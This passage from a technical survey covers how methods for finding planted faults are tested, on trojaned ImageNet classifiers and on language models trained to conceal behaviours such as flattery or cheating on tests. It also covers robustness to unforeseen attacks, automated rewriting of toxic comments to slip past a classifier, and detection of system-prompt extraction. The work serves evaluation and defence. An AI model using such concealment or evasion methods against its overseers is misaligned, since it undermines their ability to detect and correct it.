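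*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of names more directly by comparing four kinds of injected text on six models. One kind just repeated the name of the attacker's option. When added to the text being judged, it was the strongest of the four on KEV, Bosun and Liquid D1 and the weakest on Jev, AutoTrust and OpenJEV. A prober who moves from Laya to another model would therefore have to run the controls again before assuming that the name accounts for most of the effect.

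## Checking probing methods on models with planted faults

Researchers who plant a fault in a classifier know the answer in advance, so they can count how often a probing method helps people find it. With an ordinary classifier, nobody has a list of the features it uses. If a probe suggests that the classifier takes forks as evidence for "cicada", pasting forks into new photographs can confirm that one reading, but it can't show how many other faults the method missed or how often the method leads people to a convincing but wrong answer.

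### Twelve planted faults

Casper and colleagues built a test of this kind in 2023 to compare feature-synthesis tools, which construct images from scratch to produce a chosen answer. They took a ResNet-50, altered a small share of the ImageNet training images or their labels, and trained the network for two more passes over the data. This planted 12 trojans with triggers that people can recognise, and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 points.

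| Kind of trigger | Triggers and the wrong answers they cause | Training images altered | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji: bullfrog; clownfish: albatross; green star on a wallet: orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf: goose | 1 in 3,000 | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Jaguar: vizsla; elephant skin: ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank: ruler; wood grain on a ladle: capuchin | 1 in 3,000 | 82% to 100% |
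| Natural object | Fork: cicada; apple: bucket; sandwich: cellphone; donut: spoonbill | 1 in 1,500 for each trigger | 31% to 43% |

The patches were 64 by 64 pixels, in images of 224 by 224. Casper and colleagues varied the patches' colours and positions, and blurred their edges so the network couldn't simply learn to detect a sharp border. For the style trojans, a program changed the whole photograph to match the colours and textures of another image.

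For natural objects, they changed only the labels, for example by relabelling photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada". These triggers work much less often, probably because forks differ from each other far more than copies of one patch do. But these triggers may be the most realistic of the three kinds, since any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way.

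Two of the patches and two of the styles work only on one class. To teach the network that a green star matters on a wallet but not elsewhere, Casper and colleagues also added the star to photographs of other classes and left their labels unchanged.

### Nine ways to reconstruct a trigger

Each method had to produce images that would help someone recognise the trigger:

- TABOR, an existing trojan detector, searches for a compact pattern that causes the target answer. Its developers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels.
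- Four versions of feature visualisation build an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Two of them use the output neuron for the target class, and two use the ten neurons in the layer before it that most raise its score. Within each pair, one version builds the image from waves and the other from a small network that draws it.
- Adversarial patches optimise a small square pixel by pixel until it works on many photographs.
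- Feature-level patches adjust the numbers inside the image generator BigGAN.
- A new variant retrains BigGAN itself. The older method makes one patch per run, while the retrained generator turns each new random input into another patch, so a prober can quickly make and screen a large number.
- SNAFUE searches a collection of natural images for ones that resemble feature-level patches.

Each method made 100 images, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten with the best loss. They gave each method the target class, and the source class if there was one. Someone looking for an unknown trojan in an ImageNet network wouldn't know the target class and would have 1,000 possibilities to try.

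### What people recognised

The researchers ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one that combined them all. Each survey went to 100 different people. A question showed ten images from a method and asked which of eight options they most resembled. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings to the right one. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

The best methods were the two kinds of feature-level patch, SNAFUE, and the version of feature visualisation that used a drawing network and the target class's output neuron. Averaged over the 12 trojans, people using the top-scoring method chose correctly 49% of the time. If we assume that people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, they recognised it about 42% of the time and guessed correctly in an eighth of the remaining 58% of cases.

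Casper and colleagues suspect that some methods looked better than they were because people don't guess at random. TABOR's images looked essentially like noise, but they sometimes resembled the correct option slightly more than the others. Multiple choice also makes the task easier, because the true trigger is always on the list. Without the list, a prober looking at a vague metallic shape would have to think of "fork".

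None of the methods worked for the style trojans. Most of them build an object or a patch, whereas a style changes the whole picture, so they may not be able to produce the right kind of image easily. TABOR's search could change the whole picture for these trojans, but it still failed.

Visualising internal neurons worked less well than visualising the output neuron. A trigger usually activates a combination of neurons, so a picture of any one of them may show something irrelevant. Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the highest average, but the lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. However, different methods succeeded on different trojans, which is a reason to use several.

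In a further test of SNAFUE, Casper and colleagues added the four actual patches to its image collection. SNAFUE ranked the right patch among its ten results for only two of the four trojans, so it can miss a trigger even when the trigger is in the collection.

Surveys are slow and expensive, so the researchers also tried CLIP as an automatic judge, comparing each image's embedding with those of the eight options. CLIP was less accurate and less consistent than people. The comparison wasn't quite even, because people saw ten images together, while for most methods CLIP scored them one at a time and the researchers averaged its confidence in the correct option. CLIP dates from 2021, and a current model that could process all ten images at once would probably do better.

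### Heatmaps that start with the trigger in view

Heatmap methods, also known as saliency or attribution methods, need an image to analyse, so Casper and colleagues gave them photographs that already contained the trojan patch. They ran 16 methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, an older convolutional network, and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the patch's true position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using the classifier.

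Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the answer changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion also has known weaknesses, such as difficulty with features that are very small, very large or spread over several places.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, interpret this result more favorably, saying that most of the methods could approximately locate the trigger, though they failed to beat a simple baseline. The scoring may also be a little harsh. The patch covers about 8% of the picture, so a heatmap that highlighted a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48, although a viewer would know at once where the problem was.

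Denain and Steinhardt's own experiment asked whether visualisations can reveal that a network has a fault at all. They compared 24 unusual ResNet-50 networks with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting point. Four of their methods make heatmaps. The fifth, Caricatures, draws an image that activates a layer in the same way as a given photograph. For a visualisation $z$ from the unusual network and $z_1, \ldots, z_{12}$ from the normal ones, the anomaly score is

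$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{1}{66}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

where $d$ estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The bottom line averages over the 66 pairs of normal networks. A method detects a fault if the network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs is higher than that of every normal network.

| Change to training | Networks | Guided Backprop | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
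|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise, altered textures or adversarial training | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Planted trigger | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces, or one class missing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The faults in the first row are the easiest to find, because most of those networks were also noticeably less accurate on ordinary photographs, so testing them on a standard test set would have revealed the problem. The methods gave conflicting results on the subtler faults, and none of them detected the last group.

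Given ordinary photographs, Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method, detected only one of the six networks with planted triggers. When Denain and Steinhardt supplied photographs with the trigger, its anomaly score was higher for a triggered photograph than for a normal one at least 94% of the time. The heatmap was informative once somebody had found the trigger, but it doesn't provide a way to find it, which synthesis methods try to do.

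Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy, so that failing one would be stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Half of their planted triggers appeared in 30% to 50% of the training images, whereas the patches used by Casper and colleagues appeared in 1 in 3,000.

### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then held a competition on the same network, with 49% as the score to beat. Yun and colleagues, who retrained BigGAN, set a new record. The team that used a diffusion model to clarify rough patches came second, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Style trojans remained hard to find.

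Entrants could also look for four secret trojans that the organisers had planted with natural objects. This was a more realistic task, since it had no list of options:

| Secret trigger | Wrong answer | How often it works | Teams that found it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 |

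Yun's team found all four triggers, as did Nicolson, using a method called TextCAVs. An entrant who used SNAFUE found only the spoon. The most effective trigger was not the easiest to find, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. It trains a linear map from CLIP's embeddings to the network's own, so that any word corresponds to a direction inside the network, then measures how much a small step in that direction would raise the target class's score. Nicolson ran the same measurement on a clean ImageNet network and ranked words by the difference between the two results, because ranking by the first result alone would mostly list things that belong with the target class.

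Yun's team also compared the trojaned network with clean ones. This is a sensible way to find a trojan, but it relies on the fault having been planted, so that the clean networks lack it. If ordinary training on ImageNet teaches networks to associate cats with cartons, the clean networks will probably make the same association, and the comparison will not reveal it. A high score with this technique is therefore weak evidence that it would find faults in a network that nobody has tampered with.

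### Tests with AI investigators

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested their image-probing agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of built-in reliance on conditions such as an object's background. They created these faults by combining an object detector with a second model that checked for the condition, rather than by training the faults into a network. For example, a bird detector gave its full score if the background was a beach and a reduced score otherwise. A setting controlled the size of the reduction.

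Li and colleagues scored the agent's explanations much as the agent checks its own rules, by counting how many predictions of a high or low score were correct on 20 new pictures. This doesn't require anyone to compare wordings, and it works on models whose true faults are unknown. The agent did worse when the reliance was weak, and when it was unusual, as in an apron detector that preferred aprons worn by men. They suggest that biases in the language model behind the agent affect what it looks for.

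Faults with two conditions were harder still. When the fault required both conditions, such as a wooden bench and a beach, the agent identified both in four of five models. When either condition was enough, it identified both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models that write text. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right.

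The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find when planted one way than another. Average success across all the tools was 51.3% for models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and then had weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confession. The planting method also affected which tools seemed useful. Tools that examine a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but after the stronger training the investigator did slightly worse with them than with ordinary questioning. A benchmark that plants its faults in only one way, as the ImageNet test mostly does within each kind of trigger, could therefore rank methods differently from one that plants the same faults another way.

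Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an investigator can miss a fault even when a tool provides a useful clue. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool highlighted features related to the input format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Similarly, a low score in the surveys of image methods could come from poor images or from people who didn't recognise what the images showed.

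### Whether planted faults are easier to find

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association between trigger and answer, which may make the trojan much easier to find than a real fault.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, turned this tendency into a method of detection. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on images with a feature when $k$ training images contain that feature. They define the feature's strength as the effect of one more such image:

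$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

They assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data, so they remove the training images that contain the strongest feature they can find. This worked against a variety of standard attacks, which suggests that planted triggers often are the strongest feature.

They also argue that without an assumption like this, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. Adding antlers to a picture pushes CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer", though nobody planted that association. They also planted an association using realistic data, by pasting hats onto photographs of cats that were still labelled "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the prediction towards "cat".

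Training a model on a narrow topic can leave other traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared language models before and after such training. The difference in their internal representations of the first few words of unrelated web text was enough to suggest the training topic. An AI investigator with this information identified the broad subject more than twice as often as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. Researchers who plant faults in image classifiers could check for such traces with a similar comparison.

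In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 untampered models for triggers like those in 20 known attacks and found 315. Existing scanners, designed for planted triggers, found at most 65. In one ImageNet network, a natural patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network assign 94% of validation photographs to the target class, while the planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's answer on 90% of test reviews.

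This shows that tools which do well on planted triggers can miss most natural ones. It doesn't show that natural faults are harder for every method to find, because the researchers compiled the list of 315 using their own detectors, which were meant to find natural triggers. Many of the triggers were optimised patterns of pixels that nobody could describe as an object.

Planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect. Casper and colleagues chose the target classes at random, so nothing about a cicada suggests a fork. Natural faults often make some sense afterwards, as when cats made a classifier label envelopes as cartons, and a person who knows the training data may guess them. Li and colleagues' agent scored lower on unusual reliances, which is consistent with this.

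### When a wrong guess may still be right

Researchers who plant a fault in a network know one feature it uses, but the network also uses many others. The competition entrant who used SNAFUE guessed "boxing gloves" as the trigger for the trojan that causes the answer "punching bag". The guess was wrong, because the planted trigger was a potted plant. But boxing gloves probably do push an ImageNet network towards "punching bag", so the method may have found a real feature that the organisers hadn't planted.

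The problem also affects tests of whether a whole network is clean. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of TrojAI, a trojan-detection contest, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Flagging these models counted as a false positive, even though an attacker could use the triggers.

A pattern other than the planted trigger may also activate the planted fault. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured how a planted trigger shifts a network's internal representation, then searched for other changes to the image that cause a similar shift. These changes still worked more than 90% of the time after defences had made the original trigger useless. The similar internal shift is better evidence than the success rate that they exploit the same fault. The success rate alone proves little,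 because PGD can often make a clean network predict a chosen class too.

Organisers could check a wrong guess before rejecting it. If an entrant guessed boxing gloves, for example, the organisers could paste gloves into ordinary photographs and run the edited photographs through both the trojaned network and a clean one. If the score for "punching bag" rises equally in both, the entrant has found a natural feature. If it rises much more in the trojaned network, the gloves may be activating the planted fault.

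## Anticipating attacks of kinds not yet seen

Developers usually test a defence against the kind of attack they trained it on, but a real attacker can switch to another kind. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

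### Three kinds of forecast

How well anyone can predict future attacks depends on what will be new about them.

- **New instances of a known family.** A spam filter meets a new wording of a familiar scam. To predict how often such messages get through, the developer needs a sample of fresh ones that nobody used to build the filter. If 5 out of 200 get through, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 6%. The estimate holds only as long as scammers keep writing the way they did in the sample.
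- **Known attacks on a new model.** The evidence needed is the attack's success on several models that nobody used to make it. Networks trained on similar data often arrange their features in similar ways, so an attack that works on five related models will probably work on a sixth. It may not work on a model with a different design or different training data.
- **New families.** Here there is nothing to sample. A developer can withhold some known families and see how the defence copes with them, or reason from a feature that probes have identified. If a classifier treats an option's name as evidence for that option, as Laya did, then any attack that inserts the name is a threat, whatever form it takes. But knowing about one feature gives no warning of attacks that exploit another, such as invisible characters.

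New families are the hardest to predict, and most of the research on "unforeseen" attacks concerns them.

### Source and target threat models

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, turned the problem into mathematics. They describe a threat model as a rule $N$ that gives, for each input $x$, the set $N(x)$ of inputs the attacker can turn it into. The set always includes $x$ itself. A classifier's loss under that threat model is its average loss when the attacker makes the worst permitted choice every time:

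$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

The developer trains a classifier against a source threat model $S$, and an attacker later operates under a target threat model $T$. Dai and colleagues call the attacker unforeseen if $T$ allows every attack that $S$ allows and others as well. The loss under $T$ is then at least as high as under $S$, and the developer wants to know how much higher.

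The developer can measure only $\hat{L}_S$, the loss under the source attack on the training data. The distance from there to the loss that matters has two parts:

$$L_T - \hat{L}_S = (L_T - L_S) + (L_S - \hat{L}_S)$$

Suppose the loss is 0.5 on attacked training images, 0.7 on new images under the same attack, and 2.0 on new images under the target attack. The total gap is 1.5, of which 0.2 comes from the new images and 1.3 from the new threat model. More training data can reduce the 0.2 but may leave the 1.3 unchanged.

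Many real attackers don't fit the definition, because they replace one kind of change with another instead of adding to what they could do before. Dai and colleagues kept $T$ larger than $S$ in their main tests by letting the attacker use either the old attack or the new one on each image.

### A bound on the gap

Their bound depends on how far an attacker can move the classifier's internal features. They split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a final part $g$, which turns that list into an answer. The variation of $h$ is the largest distance between the lists for any two permitted versions of an input, averaged over inputs:

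$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)} \|h(u) - h(v)\|_2\Big]$$

The argument has three steps:

1. Take the most damaging input in $T(x)$ and any input in $S(x)$. Both belong to $T(x)$, because $T$ contains $S$.
2. Their feature lists therefore differ by no more than the largest distance within $T(x)$.
3. If $g$ changes its output by at most $\sigma$ for each unit of change in the features, and the loss changes by at most $\rho$ for each unit of change in that output, the losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that distance.

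Averaging over inputs gives

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h,T)$$

The result is correct but often too loose to serve as a forecast, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. In their main experiments, the features are the logits, so $\sigma = 1$, and for cross-entropy $\rho$ is about 1.41. If an attacker can move the logits by 2 on average, the bound allows the loss to rise by 2.8. A classifier that spreads its confidence evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so the bound doesn't rule out an attack that makes the classifier do worse than that.

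A further difficulty is that nobody can calculate $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues get around this by assuming an expansion function $s$ that limits the target variation in terms of the source variation:

$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

The function that gives a limit on the target variation from the source variation must increase steadily from 0, and the limit must hold for every feature extractor the developer might end up with. If such a function exists, the developer can lower the limit by lowering the source variation, which requires no knowledge of $T$.

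Sometimes no expansion function exists. For example, if the source threat model permits no changes, the source variation is always 0, whatever a later attacker can do. For linear feature extractors and attacks limited by the usual distance measures, Dai and colleagues proved that a straight-line expansion function exists, provided the extractor doesn't stretch some directions enormously more than others. They had no proof for neural networks, so they measured 315 saved versions of a CIFAR-10 network for each of two source attacks, and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. But both the source and the target attacks made small pixel changes, so the measurements are not evidence that a network insensitive to such changes will also be insensitive to other kinds, such as warping.

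### Training the features to stay still

The bound suggests adding the source variation to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda \max_{x',x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. For the second, PGD adjusts two copies of the image together to push their features as far apart as possible, and training then brings the features closer together. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Dai and colleagues call the method variation regularisation.

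The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. The StAdv attack warps the image. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack in the test: the training attack, larger pixel changes, warping and colour changes.

| Limit used in training | $\lambda$ | Unaltered images | Training attack | Warping | All attacks |
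|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance 0.5 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Straight-line distance 0.5 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| 8/255 per colour value | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 8/255 per colour value | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

Accuracy improved under attacks not used in training but hardly changed under the training attack, so a developer who tested only the training attack would have seen no benefit. With this improvement, ordinary accuracy fell by about 3 points in one case and 10 in the other. Even the better network failed on seven out of eight images when the attacker could choose among all the attacks.

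The choice of source attack matters at least as much. Perceptual adversarial training limits the attacker by an estimate of how different two images look to a person, which covers many kinds of change at once. Without regularisation, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 27.8% against a similar combination of attacks when the limit was loose, and 2.1% when it was tighter. Regularisation raised these figures to 28.8% and 24.9%.

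### ImageNet-UA

The standard test of unforeseen robustness for photographs was ImageNet-UA, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Four of its six attacks were new. Fog and Snow draw weather over the picture, Gabor covers it with patterned noise, and JPEG alters the compressed version of the file. The other two were warping and an attack that limits the sum of all pixel changes. The new attacks use gradients to adjust the settings of an effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, so they look nothing like the faint noise of ordinary PGD.

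Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks and scored each one by comparing its accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy they could get by training on that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained on the attack. An undefended network averaged 14.0 across six attacks.

Stronger training against one kind of attack eventually made the classifier more vulnerable to others. When the largest permitted change to a colour value in training rose from 4 to 16, the score against that kind of attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average on the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Training against attacks limited by straight-line distance instead gave an average of 50.7. Training against both kinds together took twice the computation and gave 50.9.

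Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) later revised the benchmark under the same title. The October 2023 version has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. The main score is now the unweighted average of a network's accuracy under eight of them. The new attacks include Wood, which overlays rings like those in timber, and Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons.

| Network | Unaltered images | Pixel changes up to 4/255 | Average of the eight attacks | Worst of the eight | Best of the eight |
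|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on changes up to 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained with a straight-line limit | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% | 39.7% |
| ViT-base, trained on changes up to 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% | 52.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% | 46.2% |

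ConvNeXt-V2-large had no resistance to the usual attack, which makes small pixel changes, but it resisted the eight attacks better than either adversarially trained ResNet. DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images, did best. Resistance to the usual attack is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to new ones, although Kaufmann and colleagues found that the two are correlated.

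The averages also hide large differences between attacks. The adversarially trained ViT did best against JPEG, at 52.6%, and worst against Kaleidoscope, at 8.1%. DINOv2 did better against Kaleidoscope, at 46.2%, than against JPEG, at 14.3%. Someone who had seen only the JPEG results would have wrongly predicted that the ViT would also beat DINOv2 against Kaleidoscope.

Combining methods helped. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training together with PixMix, which varies the training images, scored 45.1%, compared with 37.3% for adversarial training alone and 15.0% for PixMix alone. Random versions of the attacks cannot replace optimised ones in such tests, because networks' results under random snow or noise tracked an older benchmark of everyday image corruptions, while their results under the optimised versions looked more like those under PGD.

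The attacks have been public for years, so they count as unforeseen today only for developers who have deliberately avoided them.

### Adapting as attacks appear

Some of the same researchers have also studied what a developer can do after a forecast fails. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who deploys a classifier, learns of a new attack and fine-tunes the classifier to resist it. The classifier must keep its loss under a strict limit most of the time and under a looser one during a grace period after each new attack appears. Its robustness to unforeseen attacks determines how well it does during the grace period.

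Their bound no longer requires one threat model to contain the other. For any two attacks, let $r_1(x_i)$ and $r_2(x_i)$ be the greatest distance that each can move the logits of image $x_i$ from their original values. Over $n$ images, the bound is

$$L_1 - L_2 \le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i) + r_2(x_i)\big) + D$$

$M$ limits how fast the loss can change, and $D$ allows for sampling error and shrinks as $n$ grows. The new regulariser penalises the distance between an image's logits before and after an attack. A developer who knows only one attack can directly reduce only one of the two distances. The other will fall only if the network becomes less sensitive to changes in general.

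The main experiment introduced four attacks one at a time to a CIFAR-10 network. Each update fine-tuned the network on all the attacks known so far, favouring those it handled badly. The table shows the share of images that the network classified correctly under all four attacks, including those not yet introduced.

| Attacks known so far | Without the regulariser | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line limit | 1.2% | 31.3% |
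| And warping | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| And per-pixel limit | 28.6% | 35.5% |
| And colour changes | 29.4% | 34.9% |

Training a classifier to resist one new attack can make it more vulnerable to the next. The regularised network did remarkably well before it was exposed to three of the four attacks. When it was then trained to resist warping, its score halved because its accuracy under per-pixel changes fell from 34.0% to 15.4%. The per-pixel attack had not yet been introduced, so a developer testing only the known attacks would have missed the drop.

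Training from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.4% but took 61 hours, while the whole regularised sequence took 27. On two other datasets, training from scratch outperformed fine-tuning.

A wider test with 12 attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA, shows that much remained unsolved in February 2025. Networks trained on a single attack averaged 44% to 52% accuracy across the 12. When the attacker could pick the most effective attack for each image, the best network classified 8.4% of images correctly. Its regulariser, which used random noise, lowered its accuracy under the attack it had trained on by 10 percentage points. The 75.28% in Bunzel's 2026 comparison of robust CIFAR-10 models measures resistance to small per-pixel changes only, so it doesn't show that the wider problem has become easier.

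### Searching for a new category of attack

People designed all the attacks in these tests. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a program could find a new kind by itself. Their target was the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a free service that scores online comments. They used comments from the CivilComments collection, in which people had marked toxic comments as identity attacks, insults, threats, obscene or sexually explicit. The test works as follows:

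1. Choose one category to leave out, such as threats.
2. Take 25 toxic comments that don't belong to it.
3. Use an attack method to rewrite them in many ways.
4. Count the rewritten comments that the classifier accepts as non-toxic.
5. Have a language model, PaLM 2, judge which of them belong to the missing category.
6. Count those that meet both conditions.

The study compared three main methods. WordNet replaces words with synonyms. Polyjuice uses the small language model GPT-2 to rewrite a comment in eight ways, such as negating it or inserting a phrase. Discover-Adapt, the study's own method, has PaLM 2 list 25 kinds of toxicity found in online forums, picks five, and has PaLM 2 rewrite each comment towards one of those five while making it harder to detect.

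Each cell below gives three percentages: comments that fooled the classifier, comments in the missing category, and comments that did both.

| Category left out | WordNet | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 6.0 / 10.0 / 0.0 | 43.6 / 7.4 / 2.8 | 21.6 / 26.0 / 5.0 |
| Sexually explicit | 20.0 / 16.0 / 0.0 | 46.2 / 8.1 / 0.0 | 31.5 / 14.1 / 3.5 |
| Insult | 16.0 / 24.0 / 0.0 | 35.1 / 5.1 / 0.0 | 26.2 / 18.5 / 3.6 |
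| Obscene | 18.0 / 34.0 / 2.0 | 47.8 / 13.8 / 0.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 / 1.2 |
| Threat | 12.0 / 18.0 / 0.0 | 48.6 / 13.2 / 5.4 | 21.6 / 14.0 / 2.6 |

Polyjuice fooled the classifier 35% to 49% of the time, but for every method, at most 6% of outputs both fooled the classifier and were something new. Self-Refine, in which PaLM 2 first explains why a comment is toxic and then disguises it, fooled the classifier most often, 57.2% of the time with identity attacks left out. It was also the worst at finding something new, and none of its outputs met both conditions.

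The two aims also seem to conflict. If they were independent, 6.4% of Polyjuice's comments in the threat test would have met both (13.2% of 48.6%), but only 5.4% did. The share meeting both was lower than expected in all 15 cells. The conflict is clearest for obscene comments, presumably because swear words are easy to detect. The differences between methods are less certain, because the figures come from repeated samples of 50 comments, in which a single comment is 2%.

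In some of the successful attacks, the classifier may not have made an error. In an example from Lal and colleagues, Discover-Adapt turned an obscene complaint into "This is insane, lock up Maryland instead!" They count it as a failure because it only paraphrases the original, but many readers wouldn't call the new version toxic, so a classifier that accepts such a comment is arguably right.

### How far to trust the judge

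PaLM 2 was also only 76% to 86% accurate, depending on the category, when tested on comments that people had labelled, half of them in the category and half not. That seems too inaccurate for measuring a rate of 5%, but the other results limit how large the error can be.

The judge's accuracy on identity attacks was 84%, so its rates of false alarms and misses add up to 32%. It placed only 3.8% of Self-Refine's comments in that category, so false alarms on those comments were rare. If it made similar mistakes on generated and real comments, it must have missed at least 28% of real identity attacks. The true figure for Discover-Adapt could then be about 7% rather than 5.0%. The same reasoning gives at most about 9% for any method and category, so the main conclusion still holds. However, the judge could have missed a larger share of comments subtle enough to get past the classifier.

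A bigger limitation is that the missing category was new only in the sense that it was absent from the 25 starting comments. PaLM 2 had certainly learned what a threat was, and the researchers had the category on their list. The test therefore measures whether a method can move away from its starting examples. Finding a kind of abuse that nobody has named would be harder, and a judge with a fixed list of categories couldn't recognise it.

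In *Break It, Imitate It, Fix It* (2023), Sinha and colleagues generated attacks that mimic ones written by people, and used them to make classifiers more robust. This should help against new attacks of the kinds people already use. Lal and colleagues object that such methods produce new wordings but don't explore categories of attack missing from the examples they imitate.

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and current models would follow the instructions much more reliably. Lal and colleagues found that the most common error was failing to produce the requested kind of toxicity, so a rerun with a current model might well give higher figures, but the limit on what the test can show would remain.

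### Leaving one family out

Lal and colleagues left out one category to test a method of attack. Developers more often use the same idea to test a defence:

1. Sort the known attacks into families by how they work, before looking at any results.
2. Set one family aside. Don't use it to train the defence, choose its settings or decide when to stop training.
3. Build the defence with the remaining families.
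4. Test it on the missing family, and on ordinary inputs that played no part in building it.
5. Put the family back, set aside another and start again from scratch.
6. Report the result for every family, along with the false alarms. An average can hide a single family that defeats the defence.

The result estimates how well the defence would do against a new family of attacks that differs from the known ones about as much as they differ from each other. If the known families are very similar, the defence can get an excellent score on the test that does little to predict how it would do against a very different attack.

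### Near-perfect scores

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports such a score. Companies give their chatbots hidden instructions (a system prompt), which attackers try to extract by asking a series of questions. The researchers built AdvGuard, a detector that classifies users' queries as attacks or ordinary use. They left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and AdvGuard still detected 99.98% of the attacks on average (100% in three families and 99.9% in the fourth), with no false alarms.

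This is less surprising given how AdvGuard works. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, which produces groups of related queries. A statistical filter flags groups with unusually high total similarity, and a neural network then classifies the flagged groups. The network's input includes how similar the queries are and how they are linked, but not their text. All four families produce many variations on a request, so they may give the network almost the same input even if their wording is very different.

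Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard with parts removed, using three collections of conversations, and the results support this reading. A detector that judged each query separately caught 69% of the attacks. Adding the filter raised this to 100%, even before the neural network was used. The filter isn't trained on examples of attacks, so withholding a family can't make it worse. If a rule that needs no attack data catches every attack, the families share an obvious property, and a test that leaves one of them out is easy.

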